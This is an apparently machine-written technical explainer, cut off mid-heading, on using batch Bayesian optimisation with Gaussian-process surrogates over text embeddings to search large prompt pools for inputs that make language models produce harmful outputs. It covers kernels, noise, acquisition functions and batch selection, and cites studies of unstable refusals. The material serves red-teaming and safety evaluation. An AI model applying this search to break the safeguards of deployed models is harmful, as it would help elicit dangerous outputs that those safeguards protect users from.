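# Batch Bayesian optimisation for finding inputs that make language models fail

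## The search problem and the basic loop

Bayesian optimisation searches for the input that maximises a quantity that is slow or expensive to measure. It fits a statistical model to past measurements and uses the model's predictions to choose which input to measure next. The batch form chooses several inputs at once, which is useful when measurements can be run in parallel. Engineers first applied Bayesian optimisation to the design of physical systems. More recently, AI researchers have used it for red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make an AI system misbehave.

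For example, a team might need to find out how a language model fails before its public release. The team has a candidate pool of 100,000 inputs, such as questions, requests or opening instructions for longer tasks. In each evaluation, the team runs the language model under test (the target model) once on one input, and a judge, usually a second model or a classifier, gives the output a score. Here the score is a single number between 0 and 1, and higher means more harmful. A failure is an output that is actually harmful under a rule the team wrote beforehand, and the score is only a proxy for that harm. The team can pay for 2,000 evaluations and can run 100 of them at the same time.

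That leaves 98% of the pool untested. If 100 of the 100,000 inputs cause failures, a random sample of 2,000 will contain two of them on average, and about 13% of such samples will contain none. To do better than random sampling, the team has to use each result to decide where to look next.

The numbers in this example are typical. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) searched pools of 63,000 to one million inputs, with budgets far smaller than the pools, in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*. The 100 parallel slots match the default limit on simultaneous connections per model in Inspect, testing software published by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, *Model Concurrency*, Inspect documentation). The usual bottleneck is the rate at which model providers accept requests, rather than the tester's own computers.

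### What one evaluation costs

A chat model generates a short reply in seconds, but evaluations become slow or expensive when the target model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools, or when the grading needs a strong model or a person.

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that 21,730 agent runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about 40,000 dollars, or roughly 1.84 dollars a run. At that price, the team's 2,000 evaluations would cost about 3,700 dollars and the whole pool about 184,000. But costs vary widely between benchmarks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the paper behind the comparison, one pass through the cheapest benchmark costs 13 dollars on average and one pass through the most expensive costs over 450. These benchmarks also measure skill at coding, web browsing and similar work,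 so they are only a rough guide to the price of a safety test.

Stopping runs early saves money but can hide what a model can do. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes cybersecurity tests in which agents solved around 8% of the tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Some tasks took up to 50 million.

Grading can cost more than the run. On PaperBench, a benchmark in which an agent tries to reproduce a research paper, Hugging Face puts the model fees for one attempt at $400. Grading the attempt costs $66 with a small judge model and about $830 with a stronger one.

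Petri is an open-source tool for safety audits in which one model plays out test scenarios against a target model and another model judges the transcripts. According to its documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the full default audit has more than 170 scenarios of up to 30 turns each and typically takes a few hours. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the researchers ran 181 scenarios with two different auditor models, which made 362 transcripts per target, and had three judge models score each one. The team's budget of 2,000 evaluations is more than five times that number of transcripts. Developers also rerun the same tests after even minor changes to a model, as Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProEval*, a Google DeepMind paper on more efficient evaluation.

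### The loop, step by step

In the running example the search goes as follows.

1. The team draws 100 inputs at random from the pool, runs the target model on each and has the judge score the outputs. This is the first round.
2. It fits a surrogate to the scores. The surrogate is a cheap statistical model that predicts the score of every untested input and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Fitting it means choosing its settings so that the scores already in hand become as probable as possible. One such setting is how fast the link between two inputs' scores fades as the inputs grow less alike.
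3. An acquisition function converts the predictions and uncertainties into a measure of how useful a test would be. A common choice is expected improvement, the average amount by which a new evaluation would beat the best score so far if the surrogate is right. Computing it for the 99,900 untested inputs costs very little next to running the target model.
4. The team picks a batch of 100 inputs that rank well, and evaluates them in parallel.
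5. It adds the 100 new scores to the data and goes back to step 2. After 20 rounds the budget is gone, and the basic method returns the input with the highest score.

The uncertainties matter in step 3 because an input with a lower predicted score can have a better chance of beating the best score so far. Suppose the best score is 0.8, and the surrogate predicts 0.7 for one input, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.4 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the errors follow a bell curve, the first input has about a 2% chance of beating 0.8 and the second about a 9% chance. A search that always took the highest prediction would keep testing inputs similar to its early successes, while one that always took the most uncertain input would test inputs across the whole pool without following up on high scores. Acquisition functions balance these two aims, a trade-off known as exploration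 versus exploitation.

### The Gaussian process

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. Before any testing, it assigns every input an expected score and a variance, and it assigns every pair of inputs a covariance, which is large when their scores should rise and fall together. A function called the kernel supplies the variances and covariances. By definition, the scores of any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. So after some scores are observed, the others still follow a normal distribution, and standard algebra gives its mean and variance.

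Write $X$ for the inputs the team has tested, $y$ for their scores, $m$ for the expected score before testing, $k$ for the kernel and $K$ for the table of covariances among the tested inputs. The updated ("posterior") mean and variance for an input $x$, in the form that Astudillo and Frazier (2022), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, give in their tutorial, are

$$\mu_n(x) = m(x) + k(x,X)\,[K + \sigma^2 I]^{-1}\,(y - m(X))$$

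$$v_n(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,[K + \sigma^2 I]^{-1}\,k(X,x)$$

The first line starts from the old expectation and adds a correction. The term $y - m(X)$ is the difference between each observed score and its expected value, and $k(x,X)$ gives more weight to differences at inputs that resemble $x$. The inverse matrix stops near-identical inputs from counting several times. The second line starts from the old variance and subtracts the uncertainty about the score at $x$ that the tests have removed.

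The noise term is $\sigma^2 I$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the random error in one score and $I$ is the identity matrix. The term is zero when scores are exact.

Random error in the scores reduces how much one test changes the surrogate's predictions. Suppose every input starts with an expected score of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and inputs A and B have a correlation of 0.8. The team tests only A and gets 0.9. If scores are exact, the surrogate now puts A at 0.9 with no uncertainty, and B at 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.18. If a single score carries random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the same result moves A only to 0.55 and B to 0.48, and their standard deviations fall only to about 0.21 and 0.25. An input with no correlation to A keeps its original expected score and standard deviation in both cases.

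### What batching buys and what it costs

Running 2,000 evaluations one at a time takes 2,000 rounds, while running them in parallel batches of 100 takes 20. If each evaluation lasts ten minutes, batching cuts the total time from about two weeks to three hours and twenty minutes. The number of evaluations and their total cost stay the same.

Batching means that choices rely on older results. In a one-at-a-time search, the 1,500th choice can be based on 1,499 results. In batches of 100, it can be based on only 1,400, because the other 99 members of its batch are still running. The team also has fewer chances to change course in response to new results, with only 19 after the random first round. Smaller batches would give it more chances but leave some of the 100 slots idle.

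A batch can also be redundant. If the team takes the 100 inputs that rank highest individually, many may be slight variations on one promising input, and testing the first few would make the rest unnecessary. A good batch rule therefore has to score the set as a whole, which is harder to compute than ranking inputs one at a time.

How much the delay hurts depends on the acquisition function. The formula for the variance uses the locations of the tests but not their scores. So if the aim is just to reduce uncertainty, and the kernel and noise variance stay fixed, the team can plan a batch in advance without losing anything. Huang and colleagues point out this property in their own rule for estimating a model's average performance. Expected improvement does lose something from the delay, because it depends on the best score so far and the predicted means, both of which can change with each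 result.

A batch also has to wait for its slowest run, and one agent run can take ten times as long as another. *Parallel Bayesian Global Optimization of Expensive Functions* (Wang, Clark and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that works in rounds but can also run asynchronously, choosing a new input whenever a slot comes free.

### From engineering design to language models

Astudillo and Frazier trace Bayesian optimisation to papers by Harold Kushner in 1964 and by Jonas Močkus and Antanas Žilinskas in 1975, which were aimed at engineering design. Močkus proposed expected improvement. Donald Jones and colleagues popularised it in 1998 with Efficient Global Optimization, an algorithm that tests one input at a time, always choosing the one with the highest expected improvement. David Ginsbourger and colleagues extended expected improvement to batches of inputs in 2007, but it was too slow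 to calculate for all but small batches. Wang and colleagues later found a practical way to calculate it for larger ones.

In the early applications, an engineer had a computer simulation that took hours to run, or a prototype that cost a lot to build, and wanted to find the best design in a limited number of trials. In the 2010s machine-learning researchers began using the method to tune the settings of their training runs, and it spread to robotics and drug discovery. Engineers who test driving software in simulators used it to look for the traffic situation with the worst outcome. The mathematics is the same because the method can maximise a measure of failure as well as a measure of performance.

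Searching for failures in language models applies the same idea to text instead of traffic. In 2023 Lee and colleagues applied it to chatbots, GPT-3 and an image generator, and called the method Bayesian red teaming. Huang and colleagues added a surrogate that starts from test results on earlier models, so it can make useful predictions about a new model before the first evaluation.

### What the basic method assumes

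Bayesian optimisation was developed on problems where repeating a trial usually gives the same result. It relies on four assumptions from that setting, all of which fit language models poorly.

It assumes that each input has one fixed score. A deterministic simulation satisfies this, but a language model normally picks its words partly at random, so one input can lead to a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. The variation can be large. Hugging Face cites results on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, in which success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight runs. If outcomes were fixed, the two figures would be equal. Each input therefore has a failure probability, which is the chance that a fresh run produces a failure.

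The basic method also treats each score as exact. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume noise-free evaluations, and Lee and colleagues' posterior formulas have no noise term. Huang and colleagues include one, but with the same variance for every input. Even a well-chosen noise term covers only errors that average out over repeated tests. If a judge reliably mistakes a certain kind of harmless answer for a harmful one, repeating the evaluation will reproduce the mistake.

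The search also needs similar inputs to have similar scores. Otherwise the surrogate has no basis for predicting the scores of untested inputs, and the search does no better than random choice. Similarity is easy to define for aircraft wings, where two designs are close if their measurements are close. It is much harder to define for text, because adding the word "not" barely changes the wording but can reverse the meaning.

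Finally, the aim is to find the single highest score. Expected improvement has a strong justification under that aim. Wang and colleagues explain that testing the input with the highest expected improvement is the best possible choice on average when only one evaluation remains, the scores are exact and the final answer must be an input already tested. But a safety team that has found an input scoring 0.97 gains little from a close variant that scores 0.98. It would usually rather have fifty different failures that its developers can fix.

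## Modelling a language model's failures over text

To predict the scores of untested inputs, a Gaussian process needs a number for how similar any two inputs are. For text, that number usually comes from a sentence embedding. A neural network converts each input into a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, which is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Texts with similar meanings usually lie close together in this space. The team can embed all 100,000 inputs in its pool before the search begins, without running the target model.

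### From distance to correlation

The kernel turns the distance between two embeddings into a correlation between their scores. Lee and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both use a Matérn kernel, whose correlation is 1 at zero distance and falls smoothly towards zero. One widely used version is

$$k(x,x') = s^2\left(1+\sqrt{5}\,r+\tfrac{5}{3}r^2\right)e^{-\sqrt{5}\,r},\qquad r^2=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{(e_i-e'_i)^2}{\ell_i^2}$$

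Here $e$ and $e'$ are the embeddings of the two inputs, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $s^2$ is the variance of a score before any testing. Each dimension $i$ has its own length scale $\ell_i$. If $\ell_i$ is short, a small difference along that dimension makes the two inputs' scores almost uncorrelated, whereas if it is very long, the dimension hardly matters.

Suppose input A asks for an insulting poem about a colleague, B asks for the same thing in other words, and C is a question about train times. Their embeddings all have length 1, and A's is 0.32 from B's and 1.34 from C's. With a length scale of 0.5 in every dimension, the correlation is 0.75 between A and B and 0.05 between A and C. As in the earlier example, every input starts with a predicted score of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and A gets an exact score of 0.9. The prediction for B rises to 0.72, and its standard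 deviation falls to 0.20. The prediction for C rises only to 0.23, and its standard deviation stays at 0.30.

These numbers depend heavily on the length scale. At 1.0, the failure on A would raise the train question to 0.44, which is far too high. At 0.1, even the paraphrase would rise only to 0.21, so each failure found would provide almost no information about where to find others.

A linear kernel is simpler. It takes the dot product of the two embeddings, so it assumes that the score is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates. A model with this kernel can learn that scores rise steadily in some direction, such as from polite requests to abusive ones, but it cannot represent an isolated pocket of failures surrounded by safe inputs.

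### What the search can choose from

A fixed candidate pool is the easiest space to search, because the team can compute the acquisition function for every input in it. But the search can only find failures that inputs in the pool trigger.

Editing the pool's members enlarges the search space. Lee and colleagues replace words with alternatives that a language model proposes. A 15-word input with 20 alternatives for each word has 300 one-word edits and 42,000 two-word edits, so scoring every edit of every pool member is infeasible. Their method therefore uses one Gaussian process to choose which pool member to edit and another to choose the edit.

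A team can also describe its tests by a grid of attributes, as *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) did for vision systems. A language-model agent picks one keyword from each of several categories, software turns the keywords into an image, and the system under test passes or fails. A separate Gaussian process for each category tracks which keywords are associated with failures, and its choice overrides the agent's in a set fraction of steps (10% in the experiments).

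They first tried it on a classifier of coloured handwritten digits, with ten digits and ten colours. To plant failures, they removed every 7, every cyan digit or ten random digit-colour pairs from the training data. The method found failures much faster when a whole digit or colour was missing than when random pairs were. This is to be expected with a separate model for each category, because a failure that needs one particular digit in one particular colour has little effect on either model.

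The other test used AirTrack, which detects nearby aircraft, on a grid of 1,440 combinations of time of day, cloud, background, season and weather. Overrides by the Gaussian process found failures faster than random overrides. Letting the agent decide when to consult the Gaussian process worked clearly worse, partly because the agent could pick combinations it had already tested. For a language model, the categories might be the topic, the user's stated role and the language of the conversation. Martin and colleagues tested no language models, and nobody can be sure in advance that such categories capture what makes a model fail.

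A generator model removes the need to list the inputs. Huang and colleagues use the surrogate to pick pool members that will probably make the target model fail, then ask a generator to write a harder case with the same features. With Gemini 3 Pro as the generator and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target, 40% of the new general reasoning questions caused failures, against 22% when the examples were picked from the pool at random. For school mathematics, the figures were 28% and 6%. The surrogate has only loose control over this search, because the generator decides what the new text says. The generator can also write faulty questions. The researchers checked 80 of the questions by hand and found that Gemini 3 Pro's answers to eight were wrong, although the target had also got seven of those eight wrong.

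### Do similar inputs get similar scores?

All of this relies on scores changing gradually across the embedding space. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar assumption. Its benchmark contains ambiguous requests that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose, each in five wordings with the same meaning. The target model answered some wordings safely and others unsafely in about 25% of these sets of five, and answered all five unsafely in another 21%.

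The result for one wording is still strong evidence about the results for its paraphrases, although those figures seem to count against the smoothness assumption. A set with mixed results has between one and four unsafe answers, so when one wording produced an unsafe answer, the other four all did too in somewhere between 51% and 81% of cases. If the five results had been independent, that share would have been at most about 3%. A search that tests paraphrases of a failure will usually find more failures, but there will be many exceptions.

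Some of the exceptions come from chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a test of Llama 3.1 8B on 876 harmful prompts, each run under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. For 32% of the prompts, the model complied under some combinations and refused under others, although the wording stayed the same.

Chance explains only part of the roughness in the scores. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness, and still found models refusing one prompt while accepting close neighbours in embedding space. They used about 10,000 harmless prompts, many of them paraphrases of one another, and chose them to look moderately risky. Their results therefore probably overstate how rough the scores are across an ordinary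 pool. They studied wrongful refusals, and harmful answers may follow a different pattern.

The judge also introduces jumps in the score. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), the safety score from Llama Guard 3 8B, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, could change by more than 0.9 when only the wording of a refusal changed. Such jumps were rare, since the average score for every wording stayed above 0.95.

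Developers want some jumps in a model's behaviour between similar prompts. OpenSafeIntent pairs harmless and malicious versions of the same task, which may differ by a few words about the user's purpose. A well-trained model should respond very differently to the two versions, even if their embeddings are nearly identical.

When very similar inputs get opposite scores, a Gaussian process without a noise term can fit them only with a short length scale, so each test gives little information about other inputs. A noise term models the disagreement as random error, so the length scale can stay longer. This preserves the broad pattern but blurs real boundaries between safe and unsafe inputs.

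### Hundreds of dimensions

Recent work has shown that, at least on the standard test problems, Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process can work beyond about 20 dimensions, which researchers long believed was its limit. Sentence embeddings have far more dimensions than that.

Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, traced many of the old failures to the way software fits the length scales. If every coordinate runs from 0 to 1, two random points in 1,000 dimensions are typically about 13 apart. With a common default starting length scale of 0.69, their correlation is practically zero. Every input then looks unrelated to every other, and small changes to the length scale don't affect the fit, so the fitting algorithm stays where it started. Starting from a length scale that grows with the square root of the number of dimensions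 largely fixes this. Embeddings of length 1 avoid the problem because they are at most 2 apart, but rescaling each coordinate to run from 0 to 1, a common preparatory step, brings it back.

Another difficulty is that a few hundred scores cannot determine hundreds of separate length scales. Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026), in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, show that the fit to the data depends on the length scales only through the distances between pairs of tested inputs, and $n$ inputs have $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Ten inputs give 45 distances, so in more than 45 dimensions some changes to the length scales leave the fit unchanged. Those changes can still alter the predictions for untested inputs, and so affect which input is chosen next. The team's first round of 100 inputs gives 4,950 distances, which is more than the number of dimensions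 in most embeddings. This ambiguity is then no longer guaranteed, but the data may still constrain many of the length scales only weakly.

Their remedy is to fit one length scale for all dimensions. In 100-dimensional test problems built with a different length scale in every dimension, this gave better search results than fitting separate length scales at three levels of variation. It did worse in an extreme case, where the length scales were drawn from a range whose maximum was 199 times its minimum. On six more realistic problems with 100 to 6,392 dimensions, the single length scale did clearly better on some and about as well on most of the others, and it was faster to fit. It looks like the safer default for a team with 2,000 evaluations and a 768-dimensional embedding.

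Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) used a linear kernel in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*. The plain version often failed because a linear model predicts the highest scores at the edges of the space, so the search goes there. After they mapped the inputs onto a sphere, which has no edges, the linear kernel matched the best existing methods on problems with 60 to 6,392 dimensions. Embeddings of length 1 already lie on a sphere.

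The linear model works surprisingly well for such a crude model. It predicted worse than a more flexible kernel on randomly chosen points, but just as well on the points that a search later chose, possibly because those points lie close together and almost any smooth function looks linear at close range. Papenmeier and colleagues similarly conclude that, near 1,000 dimensions, methods succeed because they search close to the best points found so far, and that the surrogate need not fit well elsewhere. They also warn that some popular test problems have a simple structure that favours long length scales.

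It is unclear how far this applies to text. In most of these problems the search can take a small step in any direction, whereas a fixed pool of texts may contain nothing close to the best input found so far. A search that stays close to its best result will also mostly find variants of one failure.

### How well embeddings predict safety scores

The most direct measurements come from Huang and colleagues, who estimated how often Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed with human safety labels on four datasets, using 1% of each. The surrogate, which used embeddings compressed to 16 dimensions, did worse than random sampling on three of the four.

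| Dataset | Average error, random sampling | Error, surrogate on embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| DICES (chatbot conversations) | 0.100 | 0.178 |
| DIVE (generated images) | 0.108 | 0.117 |
| ToxicChat (user messages to chatbots) | 0.064 | 0.125 |
| JigSaw (online comments) | 0.053 | 0.048 |

In this test the model was rating the safety of content, not answering harmful requests. Estimating an average also requires a more accurate surrogate than finding failures does, because a search needs only some of its high predictions to be right. When Huang and colleagues used embeddings to pick likely failures from a fixed pool, 48% of the picks on general reasoning questions were failures, compared with 17% of random picks. On school mathematics the figures were 30% and 7%. These failures were reasoning errors. The surrogate could also use other models' past results, so the embeddings may not explain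 all of the improvement.

Lee and colleagues measured a cruder predictor, the offensiveness of the input itself. Across four pools, its correlation with the offensiveness of the chatbot's reply ranged from 0.24 to 0.46, so it accounted for between 6% and 21% of the variation. This predictor is weak but takes almost no compute, and they added it to the embedding as an extra dimension in some versions of their method.

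### Scores that only pass or fail

A normal distribution has no upper or lower limit, while the team's scores run from 0 to 1. If the surrogate predicts 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2, it assigns a 31% probability to impossible scores above 1. The mismatch is worst when the judge gives only 0 or 1. After the first failure, the best score is already 1, so any expected improvement the Gaussian model still predicts is an artefact.

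For scores strictly between 0 and 1, the team can stretch the scale with a logistic transformation and fit the Gaussian process to the result. That does not work for scores of exactly 0 or 1, which the transformation sends to infinity. The standard alternative for pass-or-fail results is to place the Gaussian process on a hidden quantity $g(x)$ that can take any value, and convert it into a failure probability:

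$$P(\text{failure at }x)=\Phi(g(x))\quad\text{or}\quad \frac{1}{1+e^{-g(x)}}$$

The version with $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, is the probit model, and the other is the logistic model. In the probit model, hidden values of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to failure probabilities of 50%, 84% and 98%. The predictions always lie between 0 and 1.

With a probit or logistic model, the exact formulas for the updated mean and variance no longer apply, so the software has to approximate them, which takes longer and adds error. Huang and colleagues tried one such classifier on two reasoning benchmarks. On the first, its error in estimating the failure rate was 0.165, compared with 0.062 for random sampling. On the second, it was 0.052, compared with 0.065. They kept the Gaussian model even though all their scores were 0 or 1, but noted that the alternative needs more study. They were estimating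 an average, in which errors on individual inputs can cancel out. A team that wants the failure probability of a particular input has more reason to use the probit or logistic model.

### The cost of fitting

Exact fitting requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every test, and the computing time grows with the cube of the number of tests. A modern computer can handle 2,000 tests without difficulty, even though the software repeats the calculation many times while it adjusts the length scales. With 20,000 tests, the budget in some of Lee and colleagues' experiments, each repetition takes a thousand times as long, and the matrix alone takes up 3.2 gigabytes at double precision.

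A linear kernel avoids the cubic growth because the model learns only one weight per embedding dimension. The computation grows in proportion to the number of tests and to the square of the number of dimensions. With 2,000 tests and 768 dimensions, it is about a seventh of what exact fitting needs, but with 3,000 dimensions it would be more than exact fitting needs.

Lee and colleagues keep the Matérn kernel and fit it to a subset of the results. They choose the subset by farthest-point clustering, which repeatedly adds the tested input farthest from those already chosen. The subset then covers the whole region the search has explored. But this method leaves out near-duplicates first, and pairs of near-duplicates with opposite scores are the best evidence of where the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs lies.

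## Choosing a batch by expected improvement

The team now needs a rule for choosing its next batch of 100 inputs. Expected improvement (EI) scores one input at a time, and its batch form, q-EI, scores a set of q inputs tested together.

### Expected improvement for one input

Write $f^*$ for the incumbent, the best score so far. If input $x$ turns out to have the score $f(x)$, the best score rises by $f(x)-f^*$ when that difference is positive, and otherwise stays where it was. EI is the average rise:

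$$\mathrm{EI}(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\;f(x)-f^*)\right]$$

The surrogate treats $f(x)$ as normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, so it equals $\mu+\sigma U$, where $U$ is a standard normal variable. Let $z=(\mu-f^*)/\sigma$, the number of standard deviations by which the prediction exceeds the incumbent. The new score beats the incumbent when $U>-z$, so

$$\mathrm{EI}(x)=\int_{-z}^{\infty}(\mu-f^*+\sigma u)\,\varphi(u)\,du=(\mu-f^*)\,\Phi(z)+\sigma\,\varphi(z)$$

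Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution function. EI rises with the mean at the rate $\Phi(z)$ and with the standard deviation at the rate $\varphi(z)$. Both rates are positive, so an input is more attractive when its predicted value is higher or more uncertain.

The earlier example compared an input with a 2% chance of beating the incumbent with a more uncertain one with a 9% chance. Their EIs are 0.0004 and 0.0127, a thirtyfold difference, because the uncertain input is more likely to beat the incumbent and usually does so by a larger margin.

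If scores are exact, EI is zero at every tested input, because the surrogate has no uncertainty there and the known score cannot exceed the best score so far. The search therefore never tests an input twice. If scores contain random error, the best true score so far is uncertain, and a variant called noisy expected improvement averages over that uncertainty too.

### Expected improvement for a batch

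For a batch, only the best of the q new scores counts:

$$q\text{-EI}(x_1,\dots,x_q)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\;\max_{i} f(x_i)-f^*\right)\right]$$

Batch expected improvement (EI) is an average over the joint distribution of the q inputs' scores, so it accounts for correlations between those scores. Single-point EI ignores these correlations, so the team should not just pick the 100 inputs with the highest individual EI.

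Take two candidates, A and B, each with a predicted score equal to the incumbent and a standard deviation of 0.2. Since $z=0$, each has an EI of $0.2\times 0.399=0.080$. The value of the pair has a short derivation. Let $a$ and $b$ be the amounts by which the two scores exceed the incumbent. The gap between the largest and smallest of the three numbers 0, $a$ and $b$ is always half of $|a|+|b|+|a-b|$. Both amounts are symmetric around zero, so on average the largest number lies as far above zero as the smallest lies below it, and q-EI is half the average gap. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the two scores, this gives

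$$q\text{-EI}(A,B)=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}\right)$$

| Correlation between A and B | q-EI of the pair | Amount B adds to A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.136 | 0.056 |
| 0.9 | 0.098 | 0.018 |
| 1 (identical) | 0.080 | 0 |

Even the uncorrelated pair has a joint expected improvement below 0.160, the sum of the two individual EIs, because sometimes both candidates beat the incumbent and only the better one counts. Adding a near-duplicate of a candidate already in the batch increases the joint expected improvement very little.

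A third candidate, C, has the same predicted score as A and B but a standard deviation of only 0.15, and it is uncorrelated with A. Its EI is 0.060, so ranking candidates individually would put it behind B. But if A and B have a correlation of 0.9, the joint EI is 0.120 for A and C and only 0.098 for A and B.

The effect grows with batch size. One hundred uncorrelated candidates like A have a q-EI of about 0.50, provided the incumbent is low enough that the cap on scores at 1 doesn't matter. If every pair has a correlation of 0.9, q-EI is about 0.18 for the same number of evaluations.

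### Computing q-EI

Ginsbourger and colleagues gave an exact formula for the q-EI of two inputs in 2007, and Clément Chevalier and Ginsbourger extended it to any q in 2013. The general formula uses the probability that q correlated normal variables all fall below given limits. It needs q such probabilities, plus $q^2$ more for q − 1 variables, and each requires numerical integration. Marmin, Chevalier and Ginsbourger (*Efficient batch-sequential Bayesian optimization with moments of truncated Gaussian vectors*, 2016) put the practical limit at about ten inputs. They also found a faster approximation to the gradient, the direction in which moving the inputs raises q-EI fastest. At q = 8, it cut the time for one gradient from 1.33 seconds to 0.04 seconds.

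For larger batches, software uses Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a set of q scores from the surrogate's joint distribution, subtracts the incumbent from the highest, and records zero if the result is negative. It repeats this N times and averages the results. With 1,000 draws, the estimate for the uncorrelated pair has a standard error of about 0.004, small enough to distinguish 0.136 from 0.098.

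Simulation can also estimate the gradient of q-EI. Each draw has the form $\mu+LZ$, where $\mu$ contains the predicted scores, $L$ is a matrix square root of their covariances and $Z$ is a list of independent standard normal numbers. Because $Z$ does not depend on the inputs, the software can hold it fixed and calculate how the outcome changes as the inputs move slightly. Wang and colleagues proved that the average of these slopes is an unbiased estimate of the gradient. For q ≥ 4, their method on a GPU was faster than the exact gradient formula on a CPU. With 1,000 draws per step, it found batches as good as those it found with ten million.

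Finding the best batch is harder than evaluating one. For a batch of q inputs with d coordinates each, the search has to set q times d numbers at once. For 100 inputs with 768-dimensional embeddings, that is 76,800 numbers. Crovini, Cotter and colleagues (2022) point out in *Batch Bayesian Optimization via Particle Gradient Flows* that the surface also has many local peaks, where a search that only climbs will stop. They propose searching for a single probability distribution from which to draw all q inputs. This makes the problem concave, so every local peak is also a global one. But inputs drawn independently cannot complement each other as well as a deliberately chosen set. The method also adds a term that rewards spreading the distribution out.

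### Building a batch from a fixed pool

With a fixed pool, the team can calculate single-point EI for every untested input but not q-EI for every batch, because there are roughly $10^{342}$ ways to choose 100 inputs from 99,900.

Greedy construction avoids this by adding one input at a time. The first input is the one with the highest EI. After that, the software treats the inputs already chosen as pending: they are in the batch, but their scores are unknown. If $B$ is the set of pending inputs, adding $x$ raises q-EI by

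$$\Delta(x\mid B)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\;f(x)-\max\left(f^*,\;\max_{b\in B}f(b)\right)\right)\right]$$

So $x$ has to beat both the incumbent and every pending score. To estimate the average, the software draws possible scores for the pending inputs many times. For each draw, it updates the surrogate as if the scores were real, then applies the closed formula for EI, using the higher of the current incumbent and the best drawn score as the incumbent. In the example, once A is in the batch, C adds 0.040 and B adds 0.018, so C goes in next.

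A batch of 100 takes about ten million of these calculations. The amount an input adds to q-EI never increases as the batch grows, a property called submodularity. A classical theorem therefore guarantees that the greedy batch reaches at least 63% of the highest possible q-EI, assuming the calculations are exact. However, q-EI is an expectation under the surrogate, so a badly fitted surrogate can still lead to a poor batch.

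Submodularity also means that an input never adds more to the batch than its own EI, so the team can save work by starting with a shortlist of, say, the 2,000 inputs with the highest EIs. If the last input chosen adds more than the highest EI outside the shortlist, searching the whole pool would have produced the same batch. Otherwise, the shortlist was too narrow, which can easily happen when the top 2,000 are mostly variations on a few requests.

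When scores are random, EI can be too greedy in choosing from a pool. *Improving the Expected Improvement Algorithm* proves that EI is far from optimal for identifying the best of a finite set of options with confidence, because it measures the option that currently looks best too often.

### Shortcuts and what they give up

Several older methods avoid averaging over pending results. The simplest is Kriging believer ("Kriging" is engineers' term for Gaussian-process prediction). After each choice, it adds the surrogate's prediction to the data as if it were a real score, then recalculates EI. The surrogate's predictions stay the same, but its uncertainty near the chosen input falls, so the next choice tends to lie elsewhere. The method ignores the chance that the pending score will be much higher or lower than predicted. In the example, at a correlation of 0.9, it gives B a value of 0.035,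 about twice the true 0.018.

Constant liar works the same way but adds the same invented score each time. A low score, such as the worst so far, makes inputs similar to the chosen one look unpromising and so spreads the batch out, while a high score keeps the batch close together. A mixed version builds a batch with each and keeps the one with the higher q-EI. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization Via Subspace Acquisition Functions*, warn that the surrogate becomes less accurate with every invented score, of which there would be 99 by the end of a batch of 100.

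Local penalisation keeps the surrogate unchanged and multiplies EI by a factor that is small near inputs already chosen. It assumes a limit on how steeply the score can change, and uses that limit to define a ball around each chosen input where the maximum is unlikely to lie. This works poorly for text, because changing a few words can turn a refusal into a harmful answer. A related method, pseudo expected improvement, uses one minus the correlation as the factor. It would give B a value of 0.008, less than half the true amount. If B were uncorrelated, it would give B its full EI of 0.080 instead of 0.056.

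A determinantal point process draws random sets in a way that favours variety. The probability of each set is proportional to the determinant of its kernel matrix, which shrinks as the members grow more alike. For two inputs with equal variances, the determinant is proportional to $1-\rho^2$, which is 1 when they are uncorrelated, 0.19 when their correlation is 0.9, and 0 when they are identical. Because the determinant measures variety and does not depend on the incumbent, the team has to combine it with a measure of how promising each input is, and must judge how to balance the two.

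Thompson sampling draws a complete set of possible scores for the pool from the surrogate and picks the input that scores highest in that draw. One hundred independent draws give a batch of 100, so the team can compute all the choices in parallel. But two draws can pick near-duplicates, or even the same input. Exact draws also need a lot of memory for a large pool, since the covariance matrix for 99,900 inputs takes up about 80 gigabytes. A linear kernel avoids the need for this matrix, because each draw then needs only one random weight per embedding dimension.

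### When expected improvement vanishes

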